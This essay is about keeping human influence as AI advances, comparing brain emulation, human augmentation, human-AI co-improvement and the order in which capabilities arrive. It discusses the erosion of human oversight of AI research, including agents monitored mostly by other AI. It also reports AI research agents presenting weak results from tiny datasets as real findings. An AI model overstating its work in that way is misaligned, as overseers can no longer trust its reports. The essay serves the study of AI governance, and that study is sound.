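Some supporters add that an economy full of emulated workers would have less use for AI. This may well be wrong, because those workers would make the economy grow quickly, and some of the extra money would go into AI. The social upheaval caused by emulation could also leave governments less able to deal with AI.

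Another hope is that emulations would improve more slowly than an AI built from scratch, because the brain's messy architecture is hard to upgrade, and that this would give everyone more time to react. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, doubts that the transition would be slower and mentions a reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. For example, an almost complete emulation might not work at all until the last missing piece is added. A slow transition might also leave several competing powers in place, which Bostrom considered a drawback because rivals in a race have less incentive to be careful. Competing powers are less clearly bad for human influence, since they can also stop one another from taking over.

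In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger depends on the order of the research leading up to emulation. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so by this argument the safest time for emulation is already passing.

They also argue that the danger depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if computer owners can protect their processing time from theft, and publishing the methods openly would make it safer still. If attackers can easily steal processing time, emulation is more likely to destabilise international politics, and openness may make things worse.

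Even if human minds were successfully emulated before advanced AI was built, people living now would not necessarily keep their influence. A thousand emulated copies of one excellent reviewer at a drug regulator would understand the applications and have recognisably human aims, but the regulator's biological employees might understand the copies' decisions no better than they would an AI's. Whether this counts as human influence depends on whether the emulations count as people and whether everyone else still has some say over what they do.

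### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Emulation would probably not be the last step. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an early talk by Salamon based on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes it as "not a stable resting point". The brain's design limits what an emulation can become, so a mature AI without that limit would eventually be more powerful. People who develop emulation first therefore face the dangers of introducing it and then the dangers of introducing AI, while those who develop AI first may face only the dangers of AI.

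Bostrom described the total risk as a sum. Since people have to come through both transitions, it is slightly more accurate to multiply the chances of success. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI-first development has a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, meaning that people die out or permanently lose control, and that introducing emulation has a 10 per cent risk. AI-first development then succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Emulation-first development succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 − r), where r is the risk of the later AI transition. For this to be above 0.7,

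r < 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.222

So the emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by about a quarter, from 30 per cent to under 22.2 per cent.

How much emulations must reduce AI risk depends heavily on how dangerous AI would be without them. If AI-first development carried a 60 per cent risk, the later AI transition would need a risk below 55.6 per cent, so a small reduction would be enough. If AI-first development carried a 10 per cent risk, emulation-first development could at best match it, and only by making AI perfectly safe. This fits Bostrom's conclusion that the emulation path should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans managing the AI transition.

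Eth reaches a more favourable conclusion, mainly because he thinks the transition to emulation would be much less dangerous than the later transition to AI. When he was writing, the world already had seven billion human-level minds, and none had taken over. If emulation carried a 2 per cent risk instead of the 10 per cent, developing it first would be safer overall as long as the later AI transition carried a risk below 28.6 per cent.

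But 2 per cent looks optimistic, because emulation could give a dictator ten thousand copies of his most loyal general, which no past dictator has had. 80,000 Hours warns that emulation could lock in particular values for a long time, including under a stable totalitarian government. It is unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good overall.

### Brain research that leads to AI

The calculation so far assumes that people who try to build emulations will get emulations, but they might first get *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. Building it would require understanding some principles of how the brain computes, but not copying a whole brain accurately, so it might be finished earlier. Bostrom called this kind of link a *technology coupling*, in which work on one technology tends to lead to another.

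Neuromorphic AI could combine the drawbacks of AI built from scratch and of emulation. Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve, with neuromorphic AI at the bottom. AI built from scratch might be tidy enough for its designers to give it the aims they want. Neuromorphic AI is messier, which makes it harder to align, and it lacks a person's compassion. Emulation is also messy, but Eth puts it at the top of the curve because it comes with human values. The curve illustrates his argument and is not based on measurements.

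Let c be the chance that an emulation project produces neuromorphic AI first, and suppose that neuromorphic AI carries a 45 per cent risk. The project then succeeds with probability

(1 − c) × 0.9 × (1 − r) + c × 0.55

The table gives the total risk for several values, again invented for illustration. AI-first development still carries 30 per cent.

| Risk of the AI transition after emulation (r) | Total risk if c = 0 | Total risk if c = 20% | Total risk if c = 50% | Emulation project loses if c is above |
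|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 29.8% | 51% |
| 15% | 23.5% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 30% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 36.5% | 12% |

In the middle row, emulations halve the risk from AI. Even with that large reduction, the project is a mistake if it has more than about a 30 per cent chance of producing neuromorphic AI first.

Many projects would produce neither emulation nor neuromorphic AI, which reduces both the expected benefit and the expected harm. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of delivering emulation in time, a 10 per cent chance of delivering neuromorphic AI first, and otherwise changes nothing. With the middle row's numbers, the project would raise the total risk by about 1.2 percentage points. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues similarly, without the arithmetic, that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but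 solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

Supporters of emulation sometimes present the spillover as an advantage. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes brain models as a way to study nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". *If Anyone Builds It* raises the same concern about spillover from brain-computer interfaces. If scientists began to decode how the brain stores beliefs and experiences, AI researchers might be able to use the partial results before the biologists finished.

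Eth's proposed remedy is to speed up only the parts of the work that emulation needs most. He thinks emulation will require nanoscale probes that record activity inside a living brain, because neurons do much of their processing in structures smaller than a cell, and slices of dead tissue show structure but not activity. Neuromorphic AI could probably be built without such probes. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier argued that emulation could be too, by combining automated scanning of preserved brains with laboratory experiments on neurons.

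The probes would also help neuromorphic AI somewhat, but Eth argues that they could still lead to emulation arriving first. Suppose neuromorphic AI is due in forty years, emulation in forty-two and AI built from scratch in sixty. If better probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation arrives a year before neuromorphic AI. The probes also widen neuromorphic AI's lead over AI built from scratch by three years, but that lead was already twenty years.

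This depends on AI built from scratch being a long way off, which was easier to believe in 2017. If it is now five years away, the probes make no difference, because it would arrive before both brain-based technologies anyway.

A related remedy is to scan brains before understanding them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour this for a different reason, that more emulations would exist from the start. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the work into scanning and "functionalization", or working out how the scanned parts behave. Scanning alone gives AI developers less to borrow, but it doesn't produce a working emulation. Secrecy would reduce the spillover further, but it would mean giving up the openness that Eckersley and Sandberg favour if computers can be made secure.

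### Halting AI and augmenting people

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this problem by proposing to stop AI development first. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on their book's website, that aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle, but that people are nowhere near doing it and aren't good enough at telling when they have succeeded. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. In ordinary science, failed experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but people may not survive a failed experiment with a superintelligence.

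They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would reason better. Such people would still make mistakes, but they might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when the ideas don't. The main example is Einstein's theory of general relativity, which he found by thinking hard about fairly little evidence, long before satellites gave engineers a practical reason to correct for its effects.

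The historical record only partly supports this. Einstein was right about gravity but spent decades on a unified theory that didn't work, and von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Good judgement about one's own ideas doesn't seem to come automatically with brilliance. It might come at levels of ability that nobody has reached, as Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires, but no study has tested this.

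They are less worried about the enhanced people's motives, since modestly smarter humans would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. But they take the danger of a power grab seriously. To guard against it, they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and put them in an institution with good incentives.

These safeguards are hard to combine with the genetic routes. Nobody can select an embryo for visible altruism, and parents may reasonably object to an institution that has plans for their child. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that enhancement would have to be open to everyone, for ethical and practical reasons. If so, the enhanced generation would include all kinds of people, some of whom would want to build AI.

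*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the augmentation plan can't run alongside AI development. Even researchers well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't align a superintelligence during an arms race, because they would need years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a halt to AI development as the essential part of their proposal. They describe augmentation as one of several paths worth funding during the halt, and say they are very uncertain whether it would succeed.

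### What human-first development would require politically

A halt for this purpose would have to last decades. A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that, with roughly $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly develop strong genetic enhancement within five or ten years. The children would then need 20 to 25 years to become active researchers, according to a comment on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*. If alignment took them another ten or twenty years, the halt would last between 35 and 55 years. Another participant expects the first large gains to take about fifty years, because regulators would want to see a lightly modified generation grow up healthy before allowing stronger modifications.

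Waiting also carries risk, which enters the earlier calculation in the same way as the risk from a first transition. If other catastrophes have a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, a forty-year wait carries a risk of about 4 per cent. The enhanced generation must then reduce the risk from the AI transition to below 27 per cent for the total to be lower than the 30 per cent risk of developing AI first. If the yearly chance is 0.5 per cent, the wait carries a risk of about 18 per cent, and the risk from the AI transition must be below 14.5 per cent.

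Enforcement would also become harder over time. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes large training runs, which governments can detect by their use of chips and electricity, from theoretical research, which needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. If theorists keep finding better algorithms during the halt, developers will need less hardware to build the same AI. After thirty years, inspectors might have to police university computer rooms, or governments might have to restrict the research itself. Enhanced people would probably be especially good at that research and, on average, especially interested in it.

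The governments involved would also have to share enhancement or at least be open about it. A state that suspected its rivals of secretly raising a generation of exceptional scientists would have a strong reason to restart its AI programme. Each government would also be asking its voters to give up the benefits of advanced AI, possibly including longer lives, mainly for the sake of people not yet born. It would have to win that argument at every election for decades.

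Funding the research without a halt requires much less from governments and still has some value as insurance. A forecaster who puts a 10 per cent chance on advanced AI taking more than forty years could reasonably pay to have enhanced adults ready ten years earlier in that case. The same reasoning applies to emulation, since Bostrom expected extra effort to matter mainly if AI came comparatively late. The main drawbacks of genetic enhancement are the expense and the risk to the children. Emulation research has the further drawback that it could help AI developers and so make late AI less likely.

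## Humans and AI improving together in AI research

Co-development requires less of governments than human-first development. Today's researchers can take part, so nobody has to halt AI for decades or wait for children to grow up. AI research is an obvious place to try it because progress there also speeds up AI in other fields. But the researchers must still be able to contribute as AI gets better at their jobs, and their employers must still want them to.

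### The co-improvement proposal

In December 2025, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster proposed a version of this called *co-improvement* in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want companies to build AI that does AI research with people, instead of AI that improves itself without them.

Under the proposal, people and AI would work together throughout the research cycle. They would choose problems, build the tests that measure progress, invent methods, design and run experiments, analyse what went wrong, and write the papers. They would also share the work on computing infrastructure, safety methods, and the written principles that guide an AI's behaviour. In larger groups, AI would help gather people's views and structure the debate.

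Companies would treat research collaboration as a skill to train. Current models help researchers mostly as a by-product of getting better in general, whereas their coding improved a lot because developers worked on it directly. Weston and Foerster would build benchmarks and training data for each research activity in the same way, aiming for better research and not just more papers. This would be harder than training a model to code, because a computer can't check the result by itself. To test whether an AI improved a researcher's experiment, a researcher has to run one, and there has to be some way of knowing what she would have done alone.

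Weston and Foerster claim that co-improvement would be faster than self-improvement. Past leaps in AI combined new data with new methods, as when researchers trained the AlexNet neural network on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Each leap took people years of effort and many dead ends. The ideas behind the next leaps are unknown, and AI can't yet do all the research by itself. People and AI are good at different things, so they should find those ideas sooner together.

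They also claim that it would be safer, because researchers who take part in every step have more chances to notice a bad direction and change it. An AI working alone might pursue a badly specified goal, since "solving AI" leaves out what people need. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who want AI to learn mainly from its own experience, concede that this gives people fewer opportunities to intervene.

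The paper supports both claims with arguments, not experiments, and either could be true without the other. If co-improvement is both faster and safer, companies will adopt it out of self-interest. If it is safer but slower, a company that adopts it alone will fall behind, so adoption would depend on rules that also bind competitors. It could also be faster without being much safer, because researchers might choose good problems and then accept results they barely understand. Faster progress would also leave everyone outside the laboratory less time to prepare for superintelligence.

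Even if the speed claim is true now, it may not stay true. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways, and a successful programme to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They want people to remain "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of decisions, but they don't explain what would keep people necessary once AI can manage without them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar objection in *Import AI 437*. He calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve, and wonders whether its supporters are mostly expressing anxiety about automated research that is coming anyway. Clark is well placed to know, but Anthropic is also one of the companies working to automate research.

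### Three stages and a budget test

If people are useful only for a while, it matters how long that lasts. In *Cyborg Periods*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar describe three stages that a field may pass through:

- In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which may start to help a little.
- In the joint period, which they call the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform both unaided people and AI alone.
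- In the AI period, AI outperforms people, whose contribution is negligible or harmful.

In 2023, they put alignment research in the human period, programming and trading in the joint period, and chess and Go in the AI period. They acknowledge that some fields may never reach the AI period and that others may skip the joint period. They expect joint periods to be important even if brief, because people will have more power than before and can still change course.

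Adding a person can make a result worse, even though the AI could ignore her. A comment on the essay explains that ignoring her bad advice works only if somebody can tell when to listen. If a researcher's advice is better than the AI's in one case out of a thousand, and mistakes in both directions are equally bad, she should overrule the AI only when she is more likely than not to be right. To reach even odds of being right, her feeling of certainty would have to be about 999 times as common in the cases where she is right as in the cases where she is wrong.

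The same comment proposes a test that asks how best to divide $1,000 between human labour and AI on a project. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the joint period, the best split includes both, and would still include both if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving one dollar to human labour would make the result worse.

Chess shows how much this choice of test matters. One reader of *Cyborg Periods* doubted that people had become useless at chess and pointed to a forum discussion suggesting that human-engine teams still beat engines alone. A second reader argued that a person with an engine must be at least as strong as the engine alone, because she can always play the move it recommends. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult engines. On this view, chess will leave the joint period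 only when correspondence play becomes so routine that people stop playing it.

Someone replying to the first reader noted that the forum's main evidence was an interview from 2016, and guessed that anyone willing to pay, say, a million dollars for a top human partner would now get better results by spending it on more computing power. Both sides could be right, since a person may still add a little to a given engine but be a poor use of the budget. Nobody in the discussion cited a recent match that settles the question, and strong players and engines now draw so often that any remaining human contribution would be hard to detect.

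The budget comparison is more relevant for AI companies because they pay for salaries and computing power from the same budget. A company could automate a research job even if its researchers were still slightly improving the work.

### Evidence on human-AI teams

The best evidence up to 2023 comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper draws 370 comparisons from these experiments and expresses each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

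On average, teams of humans and AI substantially outperformed people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the contrast:

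| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

There was room for improvement in both tasks. If people and AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95 per cent of the time on birds and 88 per cent on hotel reviews. People working with AI achieved most of that improvement on birds, but on reviews they did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People usually made the final decision in these experiments, so someone who was bad at judging this could overrule a good recommendation.

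The type of task mattered too. Working as a team hurt performance when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to help when it was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 comparisons and might be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for AI research, which involves a lot of both.

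Most of those experiments used AI from before the current generation of chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated version of the meta-analysis by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI. It includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which overlap with the earlier set. The pattern is much the same, with human-AI teams doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18).

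Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons support the second figure, because few researchers tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the authors checked just 30 papers at each step. The comparison is also biased. When two scores are close and noisy, the higher one is partly due to luck, so comparing the team with the higher score makes the team look a bit worse than it is. This bias probably can't explain the whole loss, but the loss's exact size is unreliable.

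Dividing a task between people and AI may help. Teams that did this performed better in the 2026 data, though the researchers caution that those studies may have differed in other ways. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance.

Letting people learn may help as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most gave participants no feedback on how their decisions turned out. Teams did better than either party alone in studies that provided both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but did worse in studies that provided explanations without feedback. The evidence is again only correlational, but it makes sense because explanations are of limited use to people who never find out which ones were wrong.

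None of these experiments tests co-development directly. The participants mostly did short tasks with an AI that was new to them, whereas a researcher might work with successive models for years. The experiments do show that putting a person in charge of a stronger AI doesn't reliably combine the strengths of both. Someone has to arrange the work so that people judge the parts they are good at, and then show them their mistakes.

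### When help turns into a case for automation

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how better AI can turn a useful partner into a liability. In the model, a person has to estimate something uncertain, such as how much a new training method will improve an AI model. There are many small clues of equal quality. The person has seen some, the AI has seen some, and each reports the average of the clues it has seen.

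In the model, an estimate's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, and it rises in proportion to the number of clues. Background knowledge has precision τ₀, the person's clues have precision τH, and the AI's clues have precision τA. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person had already seen.

The person makes one mistake, known as correlation neglect. She treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own and so counts the shared clues twice. A doctor does this when she takes an AI's agreement as confirmation without realising that both relied on the same blood test. The average squared errors are

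person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τH)

AI alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τA)

person with AI = 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

If there is no overlap, the last term disappears and the team outperforms both the person and the AI alone. Otherwise the term lowers the team's performance, and above a certain level of AI precision this loss exceeds the person's contribution. The table gives these AI precision thresholds as multiples of the person's precision, assuming background knowledge is as precise as the person's clues.

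| Overlap | Person alone does best | Team does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | up to 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 45% | never | up to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 67% | up to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 | above 1.1 |
| 85% | up to 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is 67 per cent, a weak AI does harm, a slightly better one helps, and one only a little more precise than the person should work alone. When the overlap is 85 per cent, there is no period in which the person and the AI should work together.

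Independent evidence can be very valuable, though. For example, a disease might affect one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI might each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the same person, the chance rises to 83 per cent, provided that they relied on different evidence.

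In this model, the case for automation rests only on the person's failure to allow correctly for the clues she shares with the AI. If she did, the team would do at least as well as the AI, however good the AI became. The model also assumes that she never learns, that her time costs nothing and that she and the AI want the same thing. Learning would lengthen the period in which they work together, while paying her a salary would shorten it. If the AI had different aims, there would be a reason to keep her other than accuracy.

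Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to supply what people miss instead of what they already know. This gives Weston and Foerster's proposal a more specific goal, since an AI trained this way would stay useful as a partner for longer. Companies may be doing the reverse when they give agents the same documents and chat logs that their researchers read. This makes the agents better, but it can also increase the overlap between what the agents and the researchers know.

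### Who does the research at AI companies

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. Its index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

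Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Close human direction was therefore still the most common arrangement in August, covering roughly two-thirds of the work.

The method leaves a lot of room for error. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. A model may overestimate its own share of the work, and two copies may make the same error. The share of tasks also doesn't measure influence, because a person who writes only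 the high-level prompt may still decide what the project is for.

It is also unclear how much checking "supervises" involves. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reached a human. Researchers also look at their own agents' work, but AI does almost all of the company-wide checking.

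OpenAI's figures give a better idea of what people still do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company claims to have built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

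Those interventions suggest that a little human labour was still worth buying, which the budget test requires for a joint period. They don't prove it, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the tasks would have succeeded without them.

OpenAI's spending is further evidence of this. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, or about $2,200 per working day, agents account for about a fifth of the combined cost of researcher and agents at the median, and about three-quarters for the top tenth. These shares exclude the computing power for experiments, and OpenAI's actual split may not be the best one.

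Data on how people use Claude for coding also suggest that human skill still matters. Anthropic found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction and succeeded more often, though experts did only modestly better than intermediate users.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of AI agents working without human help. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

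The agents did all the engineering unaided, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the human authors', then tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

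Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways, but both companies have released stronger models since. These weaknesses could also disappear quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that, over fifteen months, AI systems went from reproducing about a fifth of the published studies in one benchmark to nearly all of them. That task is much easier to check than original research, which may be why AI systems learned to do it first.

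This evidence suggests that AI research was in its joint period in autumn 2026, with AI doing most of the engineering and people supplying most of the judgment. It is less clear that the companies were heading for co-development. That requires researchers to get better at understanding the work, and none of these measures track whether they are doing so. OpenAI also wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and need less human input. This plan is close to the opposite of what Weston and Foerster propose.

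### The pressure to drop human steps

Companies will be tempted to remove people from AI research before people stop being useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole.

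If a project needs 80 days of building and 20 days of human review, halving the review reduces the total from 100 days to 90, so projects go through 11 per cent faster. If AI then makes the building ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days with full review and 18 with half, so halving the review makes it 56 per cent faster. This makes cutting review far more tempting, even though the review may catch just as many mistakes as before.

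A company could respond by keeping people only for the big decisions. The Decoder describes a scenario, which Anthropic considers its current path, in which humans still control the direction while 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would have just under five minutes a day to direct the equivalent of one full-time worker at the lower figure, and about 29 seconds at the higher one. They could still choose the goals, but they would have to accept almost everything else without checking it.

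Competition puts laboratories that hold back at a disadvantage. Anthropic argues that if one laboratory paused alone, the only effect would be to change who leads, and the same reasoning applies to a laboratory that kept slow human steps while its rivals dropped them. This pressure can be exaggerated, since human review also prevents expensive failures, and a company that skips it may lose more time than it saves. But that gives companies a reason to keep reviewers only as long as they catch enough problems to justify the delay.

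In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) accept that the case for keeping people involved because they improve performance may weaken as AI improves, but they offer two other reasons. People may value taking part itself, either because they learn from it or because they will have to answer for the result. For example, a doctor may need to approve an AI's treatment plan because she is still responsible for the patient.

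Their more original argument is that people often don't know what they want until they see some options. Someone may begin by caring equally about quality and cost, then find that all the options cost about the same and decide to care mostly about quality. An AI couldn't have learned her final preference at the start because she hadn't formed it yet. Much of AI research is like this. A team that wants a "helpful" or "honest" model may only find out what it means by those words by arguing over examples of what a model does.

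This is a good reason to keep asking people what they want, but a weaker one to keep them in the research itself. Choosing between finished models takes far less understanding than helping to design them, and an AI might learn to predict people's choices. The argument also applies less to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a model conceals its aims.

Neither reason protects a company much from a faster competitor. Doctors keep their role partly because the law holds them responsible, even if an AI could do the work more cheaply. A research company that promises to keep people involved can break that promise, or keep a review step that no longer catches anything. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what employees have. The evaluators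 could plant faults in the agents' work and count how many the human reviewers find.

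## Which AI capabilities arrive first

AI doesn't pass people in every field at once. In METR's November results, models finished week-long software tasks but still scored philosophical arguments worse than people do. So even if human abilities don't change, people might keep more influence if some AI capabilities arrive before others.

For the drug regulator, it matters whether AI can write convincing applications before it can find the faults in them. Suppose the writing AI is ready in month 12 and the checking AI in month 20. Companies then have eight months to get weak drugs past the reviewers. Bringing the checking AI forward by nine months would remove that gap without slowing AI overall or making the reviewers more capable.

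### Differential technological development

*Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced differential technological development, argues for changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bans probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, he argued, because too many countries and companies could build it. Rules that are sometimes broken may be enough to control ozone-destroying chemicals, but not nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal. So Bostrom wanted defences against nanobots in place before many powers could attack with them. He also wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

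Nielsen thinks this view is too pessimistic about bans, which can be useful even if some determined people get around them. Opponents of nuclear power seem to have stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor without outlawing them, by making them too expensive to develop. Monopolies can also slow the spread of a technology. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced chip-printing machines, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. The United States has used ASML's dominance to restrict China's access to the machines.

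Telling which technologies protect people is a harder problem. Technologies that seem defensive can also help an attacker. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, and an attacker could vaccinate its own people before spreading a disease. Bostrom's list of technologies to promote included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and superintelligence, which few people would now call protective. Nielsen wonders whether the label depends on which danger people are discussing at the time, which for many in 2002 was nanotechnology.

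AI capabilities are at least as ambiguous. An AI that finds software flaws protects a hospital that runs it on its own systems and endangers one that doesn't. Nielsen concludes that independent people with different views should keep re-evaluating whether a line of work reduces risk. He finds that the answer is often reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. This favours steering AI capabilities a year or two away over planning for 2050.

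Nielsen also explains why markets supply some kinds of safety and neglect others. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year. Passengers could see the danger, the Comet never fully recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets work much less well when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. A company has much more reason to pay for an AI that sells more of its drug next month than for one that warns society that its regulators are losing control.

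### Coordination, research or culture first

In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar sketch three orders in which AI might transform the decisive fields. In two of them, AI automates coordination between people before it automates AI research. Companies and governments could then use fairly narrow AI systems to find agreements, check that everyone keeps them and set limits on more powerful systems. A coalition might even become strong enough to enforce safety rules on everyone. This order leaves people the most choices, because they would have better tools for reaching agreement before they had to decide how far to take AI.

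In the third trajectory, AI becomes good at AI research first. It would then improve faster in every other field, and people would have to negotiate about it using the institutions they have now. By the time two governments had agreed on how to inspect each other's data centres, the systems they were worried about might be several generations old. Kulveit and Hadshar think this order could still turn out well if AI automates research on alignment faster than research on making AI more powerful. People might then still have some influence over the goals of the resulting systems, even if they decide little about the pace.

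If AI becomes capable of cultural influence and AI research before other things, voters and ministers keep all their formal powers, but AI increasingly shapes how they want to use them. New ideologies might push governments to nationalise AI companies, make concern about AI sentience a driving force in research, or persuade people that handing power to AI is virtuous. People could then vote to give up their influence, and later votes could not easily restore it. This order is the hardest for the people living through it to notice, because people who have changed their minds usually think they had good reasons.

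The fields also affect each other. Kulveit and Hadshar observe that people tend to see their own field as decisive. A researcher easily sees how automated research would change politics, but automated persuasion would also change research by making some ideas unpopular and moving money and talent elsewhere. They doubt that anyone can predict the trajectory, and put more hope in getting good at correcting course.

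Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the world is closer to the trajectory where AI becomes good at AI research first. AI already does most of the engineering at those companies, while treaty negotiation seems to have changed much less.

### Tools worth bringing forward

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, proposes speeding up three groups of AI applications:

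- Tools for understanding, such as AI forecasters, fact-checkers and help with philosophical questions.
- Tools for coordination, such as automated negotiators and AI arms inspectors that can verify a treaty without leaking a country's secrets.
- Tools against particular dangers, such as automated alignment research, better information security and systems that detect new pathogens.

AI negotiators could look for deals among dozens of parties, including deals that depend on facts the parties won't reveal to each other. AI arms inspectors could make agreements possible when every side wants one but no side trusts the others to keep it. If AI could do alignment research early enough, making AI safe might become largely a matter of buying enough computing power.

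Developers can make such tools available sooner by collecting training examples, building tests that score a model's work, and writing the software that lets a general model do a particular job. AI companies and governments can reserve computing power for them. Making the tools easy to use and trustworthy can also help institutions adopt them quickly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect these efforts to speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by perhaps years.

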